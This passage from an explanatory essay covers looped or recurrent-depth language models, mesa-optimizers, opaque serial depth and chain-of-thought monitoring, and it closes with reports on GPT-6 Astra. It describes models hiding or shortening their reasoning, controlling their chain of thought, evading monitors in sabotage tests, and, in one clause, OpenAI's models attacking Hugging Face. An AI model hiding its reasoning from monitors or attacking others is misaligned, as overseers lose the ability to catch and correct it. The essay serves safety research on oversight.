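With 20 situations, nearly all of the best total comes from stored rules, while with 400 it all comes from search. Hubinger's group adds that $x$ has a maximum, because a network has limited computing power when it runs. A fixed stack of layers could impose such a maximum. If it limited $x$ to 5, the best total for 400 situations would fall from 20 bits to 14.4, and about two thirds of the 14.4 would come from stored rules.

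Simplicity is another reason to expect search. Training tends to produce compact solutions, and a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn of one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing among the constraints that strengthen this tendency. They also expect recurrence to help, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. A looped transformer has both weight sharing and recurrence. However, their conclusions are theoretical, and they admit that the toy model relies on questionable assumptions, such as that each situation needs a completely different policy.

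### Chain of thought already supplies serial steps

The claim that long plans need depth has good theoretical support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the problem's size cannot solve the general planning problem. A network with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

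A model that writes a chain of thought gets a new forward pass for every token, so it can propose a plan in text, find a flaw and try another. If its own text counts as part of the system, such a model could be a mesa-optimizer even with a fixed number of layers. Fixed depth therefore prevents only long searches between one token and the next, and variable depth mainly affects whether a model has to write its search down.

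### Time penalties and shortcuts

A ponder cost penalizes every step the network takes, which discourages search and favors doing the work during training and storing the results as shortcuts. Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as delegating work in the other direction, from training to the trained network. They speculatively conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

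A halting mechanism weakens this pressure because the network uses many loops only on the inputs that need them. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs need a search of 40 loops and the rest need two loops. A network with a fixed number of loops would have to run 40 on every input, while one that halts would average 2.38. A search that is only occasionally useful can therefore be worth the extra compute in a network with variable depth.

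Even with variable depth, gradient descent can reach a complex search procedure only if partial versions of it already improve performance. Hubinger's group points out that much of an optimization algorithm may have to be present before it brings any benefit. DRC shows that training can sometimes produce such a procedure, at least when the search consists of many small extensions of a route.

Networks don't necessarily use extra steps for search. Looped transformers trained on addition work through the digits in order, and Huginn's later loops mostly seem to repeat a short computation. Long runs help most on puzzles, where every instance is new but one method works for all of them. Hubinger's group would expect search to help here, but for most of these networks, researchers still can't tell whether they are searching, deducing or making well-informed guesses.

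### The objective is a separate matter

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the risk that a network optimizes when nobody intended it to from the risk that it optimizes for the wrong objective. A network that searches for digits to complete a Sudoku grid, for example, is harmless if its objective is a valid grid. More depth makes unintended optimization more likely, but it has no direct effect on which objective the network learns. That depends on factors such as the training data. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network trained to find doors may learn to seek red objects instead.

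Researchers who worry about mesa-optimizers are most concerned about objectives and search procedures that carry over to the real world. A network that solves Sudoku has neither, but a language model that operates computers might have both. If such a model had learned the wrong objective, its overseers would want to notice it planning, and they would have a much better chance if it had to write its plans down.

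### Why loops are harder to read than text

Tokens start out with the meanings a model learns from human text. At the end of each forward pass, the software picks one token, and gradients cannot flow back through that choice. Ordinary training can therefore reward a whole chain of thought that led to a good answer, but it has no direct way to adjust a token's meaning in small steps to make it more useful to the next pass.

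Gradients flow from each loop back to the previous one, so training adjusts the latent state after loop 3 in whatever direction helps loop 4, without any pressure to keep it understandable. Sheffield and colleagues think this kind of training is especially likely to make a representation hard to monitor.

Decoding tools recover part of what the state contains, such as "Italy" in Ouro's second loop. But a list of prominent words doesn't show whether Italy is a candidate, a rejected option or a step towards something else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether an intermediate step is interpretable by checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that step alone. Written reasoning often passes this test, but the decoders used on looped language models have so far identified only single concepts, which isn't enough to pass.

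### Comparing opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps between two points that a person could interpret, makes it possible to compare architectures. The table uses the earlier figure of 75 steps per layer for a text of 1,024 tokens:

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once | 100 | 100 | 7,500 |
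| The same, with a long chain of thought | 100 | 100 | 7,500 |
| 10-layer block, looped 10 times | 10 | 100 | 7,500 |
| 10-layer block, looped 40 times | 10 | 400 | 30,000 |
| 100 layers, feeding back the final vector for 1,000 steps | 100 | 100,000 | 7,500,000 |

The block looped 40 times has a tenth of the ordinary model's layers but four times its opaque depth. In one pass it takes as many serial steps as the ordinary model takes to write four tokens, so overseers see one token instead of four. With ten loops, its opaque depth is no greater than the ordinary model's, so looping is a concern for oversight only when it makes the model run more layers per pass than the ordinary model does.

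Opaque depth varies with the number of loops. In this example, a token that halts after four loops has a depth of 3,000, and one that takes all 40 has a depth of 30,000. Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum used in practice the most important figure to track. Among open models that write out a chain of thought, they found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

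*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts DiffusionGemma's opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret its half-finished drafts, and at 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that developers can apply before training starts. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-made material, such as text or code. The developers must also not have added other outputs, such as vectors, or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the classification even if it garbles the chain of thought, so a low score doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. A model with a high score has room for long hidden computations but may not perform them.

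### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

These questions became urgent on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told the publication that the model used recurrent depth, also called looping.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who helped write the rule for readable tokens, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. Kahn (2026) collected other objections in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought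 to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, objected even assuming OpenAI would go no further. This objection doesn't depend on Astra's own reasoning being hard to read, so it would still apply even if Astra loops only a little.

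OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. He wrote that the computation graphs of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This nearly confirms it, but it is Kahn's paraphrase, and his quotes from Pachocki don't describe the architecture.

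Pachocki's figure rules out extreme designs. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, the figure would limit Astra to fewer than 200, while a ten-layer block looped 40 times would run 400. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later OpenAI models may have been shallower. If Astra's predecessor ran 70 layers, a limit of 200 would allow almost three times as many. Sheffield and colleagues think an increase of two or three times is possible and note that even a doubling would equal years of growth in the depth of ordinary models.

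Also, the figure is reassuring only if it covers every hidden path. In the single-pass version of Mixture-of-Loops, for example, each pass is shallow but hidden steps accumulate from token to token. Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture, and without them outsiders can't tell how he counted.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought. In these tests, Astra performs a task and a monitor model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint influenced its answer. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while those that saw only actions did better and those that saw everything generally did worse.

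Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, much of the gap disappeared for longer chains, but Astra remained harder to monitor in two kinds of test.

Astra could also do much more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning. The system card cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of tasks models can complete this way, measured by how long the tasks take people, may have grown about tenfold.

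Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI told the models, for example, to avoid certain words or alternate capital and small letters in their reasoning. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. When Astra was told not to reason about a trivia question, it described a sunlit desk and a mug in its chain of thought and still answered correctly.

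OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. In one set of sabotage tests, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that could see everything. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules.

### Whether looping caused the decline

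According to the critics, a model that can do more in one pass needs fewer written steps, so its chains of thought become shorter and less informative. The system card's findings fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that had become more capable for other reasons.

OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes had not caused the increase in *control* over the chain of thought. That doesn't settle whether they contributed to the shorter chains or to the ability to work without one. Three days after the system card, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

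- Models increasingly mix reasoning with communication and tool use, which developers have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining makes them more capable without written reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that "some architectural changes" improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. So does lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining). Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control its chain of thought. The paper treats both abilities as imperfect warning signs and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

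This makes the critics' explanation more plausible, but it doesn't confirm that Astra loops or show how much looping contributed. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity correlates closely with a greater ability to work without written reasoning. Better pretraining could therefore explain much of Astra's change, and any looping would add to it. The post, dated 5 December, still describes Astra as only "reportedly" looped.

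Raschka questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought. Results from smaller models partly support his doubt, since Ouro's Thinking models still write out long solutions and Huginn needs written steps for school mathematics. Looping alone evidently doesn't make a model stop writing out its reasoning. A fair test would compare a looped and an unlooped model with the same perplexity and the same later training.

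| Claim about Astra | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source, reported by The Information | Neither confirmed nor denied in Pachocki's quoted statements |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement | Stated by OpenAI, without details |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor | OpenAI's tests | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Looping caused the decline | Inference from the claims above | Possible but not established |

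### Keeping reasoning readable or finding another monitor

Some of OpenAI's own researchers want to preserve readable reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to track and publish the opaque serial depth of their models. Publishing that figure for Astra would have answered the main factual question about the model without revealing its full design.

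In the system card, OpenAI treats a model's alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional one. It wants to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring but is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations. It says it will not accept a loss of monitoring beyond some unspecified limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

Activation monitors could make opaque loops less dangerous without reconstructing a whole search. Small probes, for example, were enough to read parts of the Sokoban agent's plan. But the researchers who built those probes knew the rules of the game and could label the agent's later moves. A monitor meant to catch a model pursuing an unintended objective would have to detect plans for which it might have no labelled examples.
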